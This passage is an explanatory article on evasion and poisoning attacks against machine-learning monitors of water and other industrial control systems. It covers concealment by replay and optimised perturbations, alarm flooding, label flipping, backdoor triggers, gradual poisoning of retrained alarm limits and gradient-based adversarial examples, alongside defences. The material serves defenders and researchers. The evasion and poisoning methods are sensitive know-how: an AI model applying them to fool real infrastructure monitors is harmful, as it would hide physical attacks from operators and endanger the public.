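# Evasion attacks on machine learning models that monitor critical infrastructure

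## What do these monitors watch, and what is an evasion attack?

Water utilities, power grids, pipelines and factories run their equipment through industrial control systems, which consist of the sensors, actuators, controllers and supervisory computers that operate a physical process. Operators increasingly add machine learning models, called monitors here, that use the data from these systems to detect anomalies, intrusions or faults, or to make forecasts. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained monitor while it is in use, causing a wrong output. For example, an attack can make a monitor miss a burst water main or report one that hasn't happened. Evasion does not change the model itself, unlike a poisoning attack, which corrupts the data or the process from which a model learns.

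### From the tank to the monitor

A water tank might have a valve that lets water in and a pump that draws it out. A level sensor measures the water's height and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer near the equipment. The controller compares the reading with its set points (for example, stop filling at 800 mm and stop pumping at 250 mm) and sends commands to the valve and the pump, which are the actuators. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, each cycle of such a loop can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

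The same figure also travels upwards to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, a central installation that polls many sites every few seconds or every minute and puts their readings on the operators' screens. It also raises simple alarms when a value leaves its permitted range, and a database called the historian keeps the record. Most monitors take their input at about this level. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for intrusion detectors, describes an arrangement in which the SCADA system passively collects process data (sensor readings and actuator states) and feeds them to the monitor at a fixed interval. A few monitors sit lower down, because some modern controllers run small models of their own, according to 2025 joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber agencies.

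A level reading passes through a sensor, a controller, at least one network link and a server before it reaches the monitor. The monitor has no other information about the tank, so if something along the way changes 790 mm to 500 mm, the monitor evaluates 500 mm.

### Kinds of monitor

A range alarm catches a reading of 1,200 mm from a tank one metre deep, but misses a reading of 500 mm that stays flat while the inlet valve is open and the pump is off. In that case, either water is escaping or the reading is false. Learned monitors are used mainly to detect problems like this, where each value is normal on its own but the combination is wrong.

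A classifier learns from stretches of data that engineers have labelled "normal" or "attack". The model, such as a decision tree or a neural network, fits a boundary between the two. Plants rarely have recordings of real attacks, and operators don't want to stage one at a working site, so the training data comes mostly from test installations. The classifier may label an attack as normal if it is unlike any of the examples.

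A predictor needs only normal data. It predicts the next reading from the last several minutes of readings, and its anomaly score is the gap between the predicted and actual values. When the pump is running and the inlet is shut, the level should drop by about the same amount each minute, so a level that holds still produces a gap at every reading.

The reconstruction-based detector also learns from normal data alone, and much of the evasion research on water systems concerns it. It is usually an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Having trained on normal operation only, it reproduces normal data closely and strange data badly. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, set out the calculation. For $n$ readings $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and the network's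 reproductions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the reconstruction error is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - v_i)^2,$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $\varepsilon$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The designers of the detector that Erba and colleagues studied set $\theta$ at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data, so about one normal training sample in 200 lies above it. They also averaged the error over a short run of recent time steps before comparing, so that a single odd reading would not set off the alarm.

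In a toy example with three readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the tank level is 0.70, the inflow is 0.50 and the pump is on (1.00). The network returns 0.68, 0.52 and 0.98, so the error is 0.0004. Later the level is 0.20 and the pump is off (0.00), with the same inflow. The network has learned that a low level and an idle pump do not go together at that inflow, so it returns something in between, perhaps 0.60, 0.50 and 0.60. The error rises to about 0.17, although the low level and the idle pump are each harmless by themselves. To bring the error down, an attacker must make the readings consistent with one another, which is harder than keeping each one in range.

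*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) traces the idea to statistical methods that process engineers had established by the early 1990s. These methods project correlated readings onto a few underlying dimensions and treat whatever the projection fails to explain as a warning sign. They are still in use and remain competitive with the neural versions.

The remaining monitors use other kinds of data. A network traffic monitor tracks which devices send messages to each other, how often, how much they send, and what kinds of commands they use. It may flag an unfamiliar computer before any water moves, but it can miss a false tank level sent in a well-formed message. A forecaster uses past data to predict a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or a solar farm's output, and doesn't raise alarms. An image inspector checks photographs from cameras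 or drones for defects such as cracks, corrosion and broken insulators.

### Thresholds, missed attacks and false alarms

A monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets the monitor catch fainter attacks, but it also flags more normal operation. The table uses invented counts for one monitor at two thresholds. The monitor makes 10,000 decisions, one a minute for about a week, and an attack is under way during 100 of them.

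| Threshold | Attack minutes flagged | Attack minutes missed | Normal minutes flagged | Normal minutes passed | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 198 | 9,702 | 90% | 31% | 2% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 10 | 9,890 | 60% | 86% | 0.1% |

Recall is the share of real attack time that the monitor flags, which is 90 of 100 minutes at the low setting. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 90 of 288. The false positive rate is the share of normal time that sets off an alarm, here 198 of 9,900 minutes. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide because there is far more normal time than attack time. On these counts, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate, compared with 97.9% for the low setting. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of public industrial datasets, found that researchers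 still report accuracy despite this imbalance.

Precision also depends on something no designer controls, namely how rare attacks are. If attacks take up a share $\pi$ of the time, with recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

If the attack in the table were ten times rarer and everything else stayed at the low setting, precision would fall from 31% to about 4%. Real traffic monitors have the same problem. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) tests detectors for attacks that flood a network with traffic. On one public dataset, a monitor making 340 decisions a second produced about 7,400 false alerts an hour when its threshold was set for a false positive rate of at most 1%. A limit of 0.1% cut that to 313 an hour, and the choice of limit mattered far more than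 the choice of model.

Process monitors make decisions less often, so the same false positive rate produces fewer false alarms. At one decision every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and 1% produces about 29. Blakely argues for first setting a limit on false alarms and then comparing detectors only at the rate that limit allows, since a control room has a limited number of people to investigate alarms.

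A stricter threshold reduces recall more in some detectors than in others. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), which presents a compact detector for water treatment, reports recall of 0.9988 at a threshold of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.9, precision reached 0.9940 and recall fell to 0.8910. The paper argues that in water treatment a missed anomaly is worse than an extra alert. That seems right for a single extra alert, but it is much less obvious when there are two hundred of them.

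Published figures also depend on how researchers chose the threshold. Choosing it after looking at the test data makes the detector seem better than it is, so *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* calls for a separate stretch of data for choosing the threshold. Some researchers also count a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) instead counts each moment separately. It reports recall at a 1% false positive rate using the test labels to set the threshold, but states that this figure is retrospective and that an operator could not have chosen that threshold beforehand.

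The detector that Erba and colleagues attacked had a false positive rate of 1% on two water datasets, with recall of 0.60 on one and 0.68 on the other. It therefore missed 40% of the attack data on the first and 32% on the second before anyone tried to fool it. A report that evasion "reduced recall" is hard to interpret without a baseline like this.

### The three aims of evasion

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning places evasion at the deployment stage, when the model has finished training and the attacker modifies the samples that reach it to change its predictions. If $x$ is the true input, $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $f$ is the monitor, then the monitor computes $f(x+\delta)$ instead of $f(x)$. The attacker can have one of three goals in causing this difference.

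Concealment makes a real anomaly look normal. Here $f(x)$ would be "attack", and the attacker looks for a $\delta$ that makes $f(x+\delta)$ "normal". Against a reconstruction-based detector, this means bringing the reconstruction error below $\theta$. An operator who raises $\theta$ to reduce the number of false alarms staff must handle also makes concealment easier.

Alarm flooding instead makes normal operation look anomalous. Operators become busy with false alarms or stop believing alarms altogether, so they can miss a real intrusion. Ghosh and colleagues call this inducing alert fatigue. They also note that some earlier work labels concealment an "integrity attack" and flooding an "availability attack". NIST's taxonomy, by contrast, counts evasion as a violation of integrity and reserves "availability" for attacks that stop people from getting timely access to a system.

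When a model outputs a number, such as a forecast or an estimate of the grid's state, the attacker tries to push it away from the value the true data would give, usually in a chosen direction. The attack doesn't have to trigger or suppress an alarm. A demand forecast that is a tenth too low could leave a grid operator with too little generation ready for the evening.

Control engineers are already familiar with these aims. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* includes, in its list of incidents a plant may face, false information sent to operators to disguise unauthorised changes or provoke harmful actions. A monitor adds a learned model between the data and the operator, which the attacker has to get past or can make use of.

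### Two attacks, one on the process and one on the monitor

Evasion only hides an attack, so someone must also carry out the attack itself. Making the tank overflow and keeping the monitor from reporting it are separate tasks with different requirements.

Two examples from a research plant in Singapore show the first job without the second. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, falsified one tank's level reading as 1,100 mm. The controller responded as if to an oversupply by switching on the pump that draws the tank down. The real level fell below its low mark with the pump still running. Given enough time, this would have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps. In another trial, they shut off a different tank's outlet pump and held its reported level at 700 mm for twelve minutes, intending to make it overflow. The readings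 took nearly two hours to settle afterwards.

In both cases a false reading misled the controller, but it would not necessarily mislead a monitor. A monitor that also receives the inflow, the outflow and the pump's state can detect that the water level has jumped without enough inflow to explain it, or has stopped changing while water still comes in. To hide the attack, an attacker would also have to alter the readings that reveal it.

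It also matters where the attacker falsifies the readings. Ghosh and colleagues assume an attacker between the sensors and the controllers, so a false value affects both the process and the monitor. Erba and colleagues place the attacker between the controllers and the SCADA system, so the controllers keep working with true readings and only the operators and the monitor receive false ones. A defender could expose the second arrangement, but not the first, by comparing the controllers' own records with the historian's.

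An attacker can flood operators with alarms or cause wrong estimates just by deceiving the model. Concealment also requires a physical attack to hide, but most experiments on it test only the deception. Erba and colleagues altered the attack portions of recordings of attacks that others had designed and measured how much the detector still flagged, though they later ran their method live on a physical testbed. If an altered recording passes as normal, the monitor would not have raised an alarm, but this doesn't show whether the attacker could have caused the physical damage.

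### Replay

The simplest deception is replay, in which the attacker substitutes earlier, normal readings for the current ones. The attacker needs a recording and control of the channel, but no mathematics or knowledge of the monitor. Because water use follows a daily pattern, Erba and colleagues replayed readings from the same hour on an earlier day. For a manipulation lasting 50 hours, they used data from 72 hours before.

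A replay attack is appealing because every replayed value is genuine. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Zeros and Ones* that industrial processes often repeat themselves in normal operation, so a recurring pattern is weak evidence of an attack until it is compared with the other signals. The attacker risks detection when only some of the readings are replayed, because yesterday's tank level may be physically impossible given today's flow.

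### The three water datasets

Hardly any utilities publish recordings of attacks on their own systems, so research on water monitors relies on a few public datasets. Researchers often use SWaT and WADI, which come from physical testbeds, and BATADAL, which comes from a simulation.

SWaT, short for Secure Water Treatment, is a small working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). It treats five gallons (about 19 litres) of water a minute in six stages, from raw storage through chemical dosing, ultrafiltration and dechlorination to reverse osmosis. Goh and colleagues ran it continuously for 11 days, seven of them normal and four with attacks, and recorded 51 sensors and actuators every second along with the network traffic. They count 36 attacks, 26 of which targeted a single point in a single stage. The dataset's page, SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment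 (SWaT)*, lists 41, so papers that quote different totals may well be using the same data.

WADI, for Water Distribution, is a second physical testbed at the same university, with raw water tanks, elevated reservoirs, six consumer tanks and a return tank. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page lists data from 123 sensors and actuators, covering 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. In 2019 the university issued a corrected version that removed periods when the plant was unstable, so results from before and after the correction may differ. Erba and colleagues used 82 of the sensors and left out the stage that only recycles the water.

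BATADAL began as a competition, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms. According to *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms*, the organisers based it on C-Town, a real, medium-sized water distribution network, but the readings are simulated. SUTD's *BATtle of Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL)* page describes a simulated year without attacks and about six further months with several, some of them only approximately labelled. The data cover 43 variables: tank levels, pressures, flows, and the states of pumps and a valve. The original attack data included some hand-made concealment, so Erba and colleagues simulated the attacks again without it to get a clean starting point. BATADAL also has no detailed model of the communication network, so it suits monitors of process data but not of network traffic. *A Thorough Cybersecurity Dataset for Intrusion Detection in Smart Water Networks*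 (2022) describes a successor meant to fill this gap.

Attacks are probably far more common in these recordings than at a working utility. In the versions that Ghosh and colleagues used, about 12% of the SWaT samples and 10% of the BATADAL samples belong to attacks. By the formula above, a monitor's precision would therefore be much lower in ordinary service than on these data.

The attacks also differ in character. Kampourakis and colleagues sorted stretches of attack data by their visible behaviour and found that repetition dominates in WADI, while frozen readings are typical of SWaT. They then trained a simple classifier on SWaT. It scored 85% on a combined measure of precision and recall when telling attack from normal, but 38% when it also had to name the behaviour. A monitor can thus have a good overall score and still handle some kinds of attack poorly.

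Blakely compared simulation with hardware by applying the same artificial disturbances to data from a simulated chemical process and from a real sodium-cooling facility, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, the older statistical detectors reached a detection rate of 1.00 for six of seven disturbances. On the real plant, detection rates fell by varying amounts, and the neural detectors had the lowest rates. The ranking of the detectors carried over to some extent. A BATADAL finding that one monitor outperforms another is therefore more likely to hold on real hardware than the reported detection rate. SWaT and WADI are more realistic, with actual pumps and noisy sensors, but they are also purpose-built plants whose operators staged the attacks.

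## How does evasion differ from poisoning?

An evasion attacker needs control over the input a monitor receives while it is in use, whereas a poisoning attacker needs control over the data the monitor learns from or over the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy mentioned earlier (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker must control as well as by stage. For example, someone who can falsify a tank reading today can attempt evasion. Poisoning next year's monitor would require the ability to edit the archive engineers will use to build it, or to alter the training software or the finished model.

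| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | While the monitor is in use | During training or retraining, or by altering the finished model |
| Access needed | Readings, traffic or images on their way to the monitor | Training data, labels, training software or the model |
| Persistence | As long as the false input continues | Until someone retrains the model on clean data or replaces it |
| Traces | False values in the live record, next to an unchanged model | Bad samples in the training set, or an altered model |
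| Recovery | Restore the true input | Find the bad data, remove it, retrain and test again |

Suppose an attacker evades a monitor by holding a reported tank level at 700 mm while the real level climbs. Once the attacker stops, the next reading shows the true level and the monitor can raise an alarm, perhaps a few time steps late if it averages its error. Suppose instead that the attacker had poisoned the monitor's training data so that overflowing tanks counted as normal. The monitor might then accept a true reading from an overflowing tank as normal, even if nobody falsified anything that day.

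This also means that an investigator has to look for evidence of poisoning in the training set, which could be months old. Comparing the controllers' records with the historian's may reveal nothing, because the live data can be entirely genuine. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which traces a wrong output back to the training samples responsible for it. This is possible only if the operator kept the training set. Poisoning that damages a model's overall performance usually shows up as a drop in precision or recall, but Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

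Older papers use different names for these attacks. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) follows an earlier taxonomy in which poisoning is a "causative" attack and evasion is an "exploratory" one.

### Label flipping is poisoning

Some papers on infrastructure blur the distinction by using "evasion" for any attack that leaves an intrusion undetected. In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) tested four methods of attacking classifiers for a simulated water treatment process and concluded that the methods let an attack "evade detection". Two of the methods change the test inputs and are evasion in the sense used here. The other two use label flipping, in which the attacker swaps "normal" and "attack" labels in the training data. The paper's method section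 describes the result as poisoned data and assumes access to the training set.

Poisoning can produce the same result as evasion, a classifier that misses attacks. In one study, a classifier missed 12 attack events when trained on correct labels and every attack event after random label flipping. The study flipped up to 70% of the labels, and beyond half, most labels are wrong. The test inputs were unaltered, so checking live readings for tampering would have found nothing. Calling this "evasion" describes the result but directs defenders to the live readings instead of the training labels, where the tampering occurred.

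### Backdoors need both kinds of control

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that stays dormant until the attacker presents a particular pattern, called the trigger. During training, the attacker adds samples that pair the trigger with the answer they want, and the model learns this association along with everything else. Later, the attacker includes the trigger in a live input and gets that answer.

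In a hypothetical example, a model inspects photographs of power-line insulators. An attacker adds pictures to its training data that show cracked insulators with a small yellow tag in the corner, all labelled "sound". The trained model still finds cracks in ordinary photographs, so it passes its acceptance tests. It fails only when somebody hangs a yellow tag near a cracked insulator. The tag would not have this effect on a model trained on clean data.

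Vassilev and colleagues state that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and deployment data. An attacker can sometimes control training by other means, for example by altering the training software when a utility pays another company to train its model. Researchers have proposed many defences, including searching the training set for unusual clusters and trying to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model. Most of these were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, so it is unclear how well they would work for a monitor of process data, where the trigger could be a short pattern across several sensors.

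### How much bad data does it take?

Most studies of attacks on industrial detectors concern evasion. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when attack recordings end up in training data that engineers believe to be normal. Tampering could cause this, but so could a missing label or a badly aligned timestamp. They trained 11 kinds of detector on SWaT, with up to one attack sample for every ten normal ones, and tested each on untouched data. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

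One attack sample per hundred normal ones sharply lowered some detectors' scores. Three detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40. A neural detector that reconstructs short sequences had the best clean score, 0.88, and fell to 0.44. Four simpler detectors, including one based on the older statistical projection methods, lost at most 0.07 in any condition. The most stable detector lost nothing, but its clean score was only 0.73.

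The set-up probably made the drop larger. The injected samples came from the same attacks as the test data, and the random split could put readings taken moments apart in both the training and test data. A neighbour-based detector with a near copy of an attack among its "normal" examples will accept that attack as normal. Contamination by a different attack might cause a smaller drop. The ranking is still a useful warning, because an engineer choosing detectors only by their scores on clean data would have picked some of the most fragile ones.

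### When the monitor keeps learning

The attacks described so far require access to an archive or a model. Many monitors, however, retrain on live data because pumps wear, demand shifts and sensors drift. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites two recordings from the same testbed, made at different times, that differed so much that a detector trained on the old data was useless on the new. But retraining on live data lets anyone who can falsify a sensor's readings poison the monitor without access to the archive or the model.

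In an invented case, a monitor checks the daily peak level of a tank. Every night it sets its alarm limit to the average of the last ten daily peaks plus 50 mm, leaving out any peak that raised an alarm. The true peak is always 800 mm, so the limit is 850 mm. The attacker can change the monitor's copy of the reading, while the controller keeps the true one.

A reported peak of 1,000 mm would trigger an alarm, but a peak of 850 mm, exactly at the limit, would not. Overnight, the 850 mm peak would raise the average to 805 mm and the limit to 855 mm. If the attacker reports a peak exactly at the limit every day, the limit rises as follows.

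| Day | Alarm limit |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | 850 mm |
| After 1 false peak | 855 mm |
| After 5 false peaks | 881 mm |
| After 10 false peaks | 930 mm |
| After 18 false peaks | 1,000 mm |
| 5 true peaks later | 936 mm |
| 10 true peaks later | 850 mm |

After 18 days, a true peak of 1,000 mm would pass without an alarm. The attacker could have used the same access for evasion, by holding the reported peak at 800 mm on the day the tank reached 1,000 mm. Evasion causes errors in the current version of the monitor, and only while it receives false readings, whereas poisoning causes errors in a later version that has learned from them.

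Evasion can also cause accidental poisoning. If a monitor retrains on all data that raised no alarm, the falsified readings from a concealed attack will enter its training set as examples of normal operation.

The table also shows that retraining can undo the damage, because ten days of accurate readings replace the false peaks. Averaging over a longer period would slow both the attack and the recovery. If the monitor averaged every peak since it was installed, starting from the same ten days, the attacker would need 201 false peaks to reach 1,000 mm, and another seven months of accurate readings would only halve the error.

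Kloft and Laskov analysed this trade-off for a detector that raises an alarm when a data point lies further than a distance $r$ from the average of its $n$ training points. Each false point that just escapes an alarm moves the average by about $r/n$. To move it by $D$ times $r$, an attacker needs roughly

$$nD \ \text{ points with a fixed memory, and } \ n\,(e^{D}-1) \ \text{ points with an unlimited one.}$$

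With $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 3$, that is 3,000 points compared with about 19,000. Unlimited memory is safer but adapts poorly to legitimate change, which was the reason for retraining.

They also proved that the attacker's gain has a strict upper limit if the attacker supplies only a limited share of the training data, because legitimate points keep pulling the average back. A cap on false alarms also helps, because legitimate data starts to set off alarms as the average moves away, and an operator who reacts to them can stop the drift. The first protection suits network traffic better than process data, because uncompromised computers go on sending traffic during an attack, whereas a compromised level sensor can supply every reading of that level. The other sensors still help, but only if the monitor checks them against each other.

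The few documented cases of real-world poisoning involve models that kept updating on data outsiders could supply. Vassilev and colleagues list a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware classification service, none of which monitored infrastructure.

### Kravchik's experiments on retrained detectors

The 2021 paper was the first to demonstrate such poisoning on neural detectors for industrial control systems. It examined poisoning because evasion had proved hard. Earlier work by Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that an attacker who controlled only some of the sensors would struggle to cause serious physical damage unnoticed. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to more datasets and to a simulated plant that reacts to the attack.

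The detector was an autoencoder that raised an alarm only if its error stayed above a threshold for a run of consecutive time steps. It was retrained only on data that had raised no alarm. The attacker had full (white-box) knowledge of the model and could falsify the readings of one sensor, which went to both the controller and the detector. The attack succeeded if the retrained detector missed one planned manipulation while still raising no false alarms on normal data.

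Finding suitable poison is a problem with another problem inside it. The attacker looks for a set of false samples $P$ that solves

$$\min_{P}\; L(a, w_P) \quad \text{where} \quad w_P = \arg\min_{w}\; L(T \cup P,\, w).$$

Here $T$ is the genuine training data, $a$ is the planned manipulation and $L$ is the reconstruction loss. The inner problem is ordinary training, which produces the model's parameters $w_P$. The outer problem is to find poison that makes the trained model reproduce $a$ well. The poison and the normal data must also stay below the alarm threshold. The researchers tried a simple method that moves step by step from normal readings towards the planned ones. They also tried a more elaborate method that calculates how each change to the poison would affect training.

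The SWaT tests covered seven manipulations of tank levels at four sequence lengths (the number of consecutive time steps the model reconstructs together). The simple method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and the elaborate one in 20. Manipulations that changed a reading gradually were the easiest, because the detector's error on them was already small. The simple method also worked on BATADAL at every length, and on WADI at all but the longest.

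These success rates are high, but the test conditions favored the attacker. The models covered only the three or four signals most affected by each manipulation, which left few accurate sensors to check the false one against. On artificial signals, many attacks needed several times more poisoned data than original training data. In a real plant, the attacker would have to supply false readings for a long time, during which an operator might notice them or ordinary drift might undo the poisoning.

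Knowledge of the model mattered a great deal. Poison that Kravchik and colleagues calculated for the autoencoder failed against a different kind of neural network in all 70 configurations. It reduced the second network's error on the planned attack by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack. So a detector has some protection if the attacker guesses its model wrong, but the poison still weakens it.

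Recorded data cannot respond to an attack, so the later paper added the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. In the simulation, the false readings also reached the controllers. Valves moved and other signals changed, which could set off the detector or shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. The elaborate method was too erratic to use. The simple method succeeded in all four scenarios, each of which ended in a safety shutdown, but only after the team built extra models to predict how the plant would respond. For one scenario they used nearly 20,000 simulated cases. An attacker at a working plant would need a very good simulator to run that many.

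Where poisoning succeeded, it had a large effect. The unpoisoned detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts per scenario. After poisoning, it raised none in three scenarios, and in the fourth it raised alerts only immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

### What made poisoning harder

Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences, the simplest of which was lowering the alarm threshold. Halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 increased the amount of poison needed and made many attacks fail. On SWaT the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms, so the original setting had made poisoning easier than necessary. A noisier plant may not be able to lower its threshold as far without causing false alarms.

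Longer sequences also helped, since the attacker then has to keep the false readings consistent over more time steps. On SWaT, they lowered the F1 score for detecting attacks only slightly, from 0.846 with single time steps to 0.824 with sequences of 40.

The third defence runs two detectors side by side, one using short sequences and one using long, and raises an alarm if either does. In a test on artificial signals, the attacker needed eight poison samples to get a certain manipulation past the short-sequence detector alone, five to get it past the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 to get it past both together. The attack still succeeded, so this defence gives people more time to notice the drift but does not prevent the attack.

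Detecting gradual poisoning requires comparing the monitor with a fixed reference. In the tank example, an engineer who compared each night's limit with the original 850 mm would see a steady climb within days, even though no single night's change looked suspicious. Dated copies of the model and its training data make that comparison possible and provide a clean version to restore.

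## Why can a small change in the input change the verdict?

To evade a monitor, an attacker looks for an input that is close to the true one but produces a different verdict. Researchers treat this search as an optimisation problem. As before, $x$ is the true input, $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $f$ is the monitor. For concealment, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=\text{"normal"}, \quad x+\delta \in \mathcal{X}.$$

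Here $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs the attacker can present. This set excludes inputs with values outside a sensor's range or changes to readings the attacker can't reach, and the physics of the plant restricts it further. For alarm flooding, "attack" replaces "normal" in the formula.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, stated the problem in this form for images and called the results "adversarial examples". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper first published in 2013, turned it round. They fixed a budget $d$ for the change and looked for the lowest score within it:

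$$\min_{\delta}\ s(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le d,$$

where $s$ is the score that the monitor compares with its threshold. The smallest possible change leaves the input only just on the normal side, so a defender can undo it by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore assumed an attacker who pushes the score as low as the budget allows.

Evasion attacks predate the two 2013 papers. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. The 2013 papers independently introduced an efficient way to find inputs that change a model's verdict, for neural networks as well as simpler models.

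### Fifty small shifts

Suppose a linear classifier takes 50 features, multiplies each by a weight of 0.1, adds the results and a constant, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. During an attack the score is 0.8, so the alarm sounds. The attacker then lowers every feature by 0.2. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.02, but the 50 shifts together lower it by 1.0, to −0.2, and the alarm stops.

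Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule. If each of $n$ features shifts by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction and the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, the score moves by

$$\epsilon\, m\, n.$$

With 500 features of the same weight, a shift of 0.02 in each would have the same effect. A monitor with many inputs can therefore be sensitive to changes that would look like rounding errors in any one input.

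Ordinary sensor noise rarely changes the verdict because its effects mostly cancel out. If each of the 50 features moved up or down by 0.2 at random, at least 45 of them would have to move down to stop the alarm, a chance of roughly one in 500 million. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar contrast in images of handwritten digits. They added so much random noise to some images that people could hardly read them, yet a classifier still got about half of them right. Much fainter changes, calculated for a particular classifier, made that classifier fail every time.

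A good score on noisy test data is therefore weak evidence that a model resists evasion, because an attacker chooses the worst direction in which to change the input, and noise tests only the average one.

### What gradients add

An attacker can use a linear classifier's weights to work out which way to move each feature. A neural network has no single weight for each input, because the effect of one reading depends on all the others. The attacker instead uses the gradient, which lists how much the output would change if each input alone rose slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's parameters, whereas the attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input.

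Goodfellow and colleagues' "fast gradient sign method" takes one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big),$$

where $J$ measures how wrong the model's output is for the correct label $y$. Every input moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever makes the error larger. On a linear model that told threes from sevens, this raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The shift was a quarter of the full brightness range, which is not tiny, although people could still read the digits. Later methods take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one, since the best direction changes along the way.

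Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so small shifts add up as they do in the 50-feature example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found significant non-linear behaviour even very close to the original input, and more of it in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear account therefore explains linear models well but deep networks only partly. The gradient method can work even if the account isn't exactly right, because it only needs the local slope to give a direction that moves the input towards a different verdict.

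A search that follows the slope of a model's score can fail where the score is almost flat. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files and at first found neural networks much harder to evade than simpler classifiers, because the networks' scores barely changed around many malicious files and the search stopped after a few steps. Evasion became far more successful when the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones. The networks had looked robust because the first search was weak, and anyone testing a monitor should rule out the same problem.

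Decision trees have no useful gradient because their output changes in jumps, but this doesn't protect them. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade, explains that an attacker can train a smooth model to do the same job, find an input that fools it, and use that input against the tree.

### Many slight changes or a few large ones

Whether a change is small depends on how one measures it. *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) describes three common measures. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single feature, the $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, and $L_0$ is the number of features changed. The table applies them to three ways of moving the 50-feature score by 1.0.

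| Change | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in all 50 features | 0.2 | 1.41 | 50 |
| 1 in ten features | 1 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 10 in one feature | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The first row has the smallest possible $L_2$ distance. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives this minimum for a linear classifier as the required change in the score divided by the length of the weight vector. Here that is 1.0 divided by 0.707.

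Image researchers mostly limit the $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ norm of the change, because they want a picture that looks unchanged. An attacker in a plant is usually limited by how many readings they can change. Someone who has compromised the link to three sensors can report almost any value for those three but can't change the rest at all. Zizzo and colleagues argue that attackers on networks and industrial systems always face at least an $L_0$ limit, set by the channels they can compromise and by fields they can't alter without breaking or decrypting a message.

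*SparseFool* (2018) points out that finding the smallest set of features to change is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. An attacker at a plant may not need to solve it, because their access limits which readings they can change. Even an attacker who could change any three of SWaT's 51 signals would have only 20,825 combinations to try.

Protection against one kind of change may not extend to another. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) tested image classifiers hardened against slight changes to every pixel. Four such models were 85–92% accurate on unaltered pictures, but only 5–7% accurate when an attacker could freely change 20 pixels, about 2% of each picture. A model trained against changes to a few pixels was still about 62% accurate under this attack. A claim that a process-data monitor is robust to "small perturbations" is therefore not very informative unless it also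 covers large changes to a few sensors.

### Three sensors that normally agree

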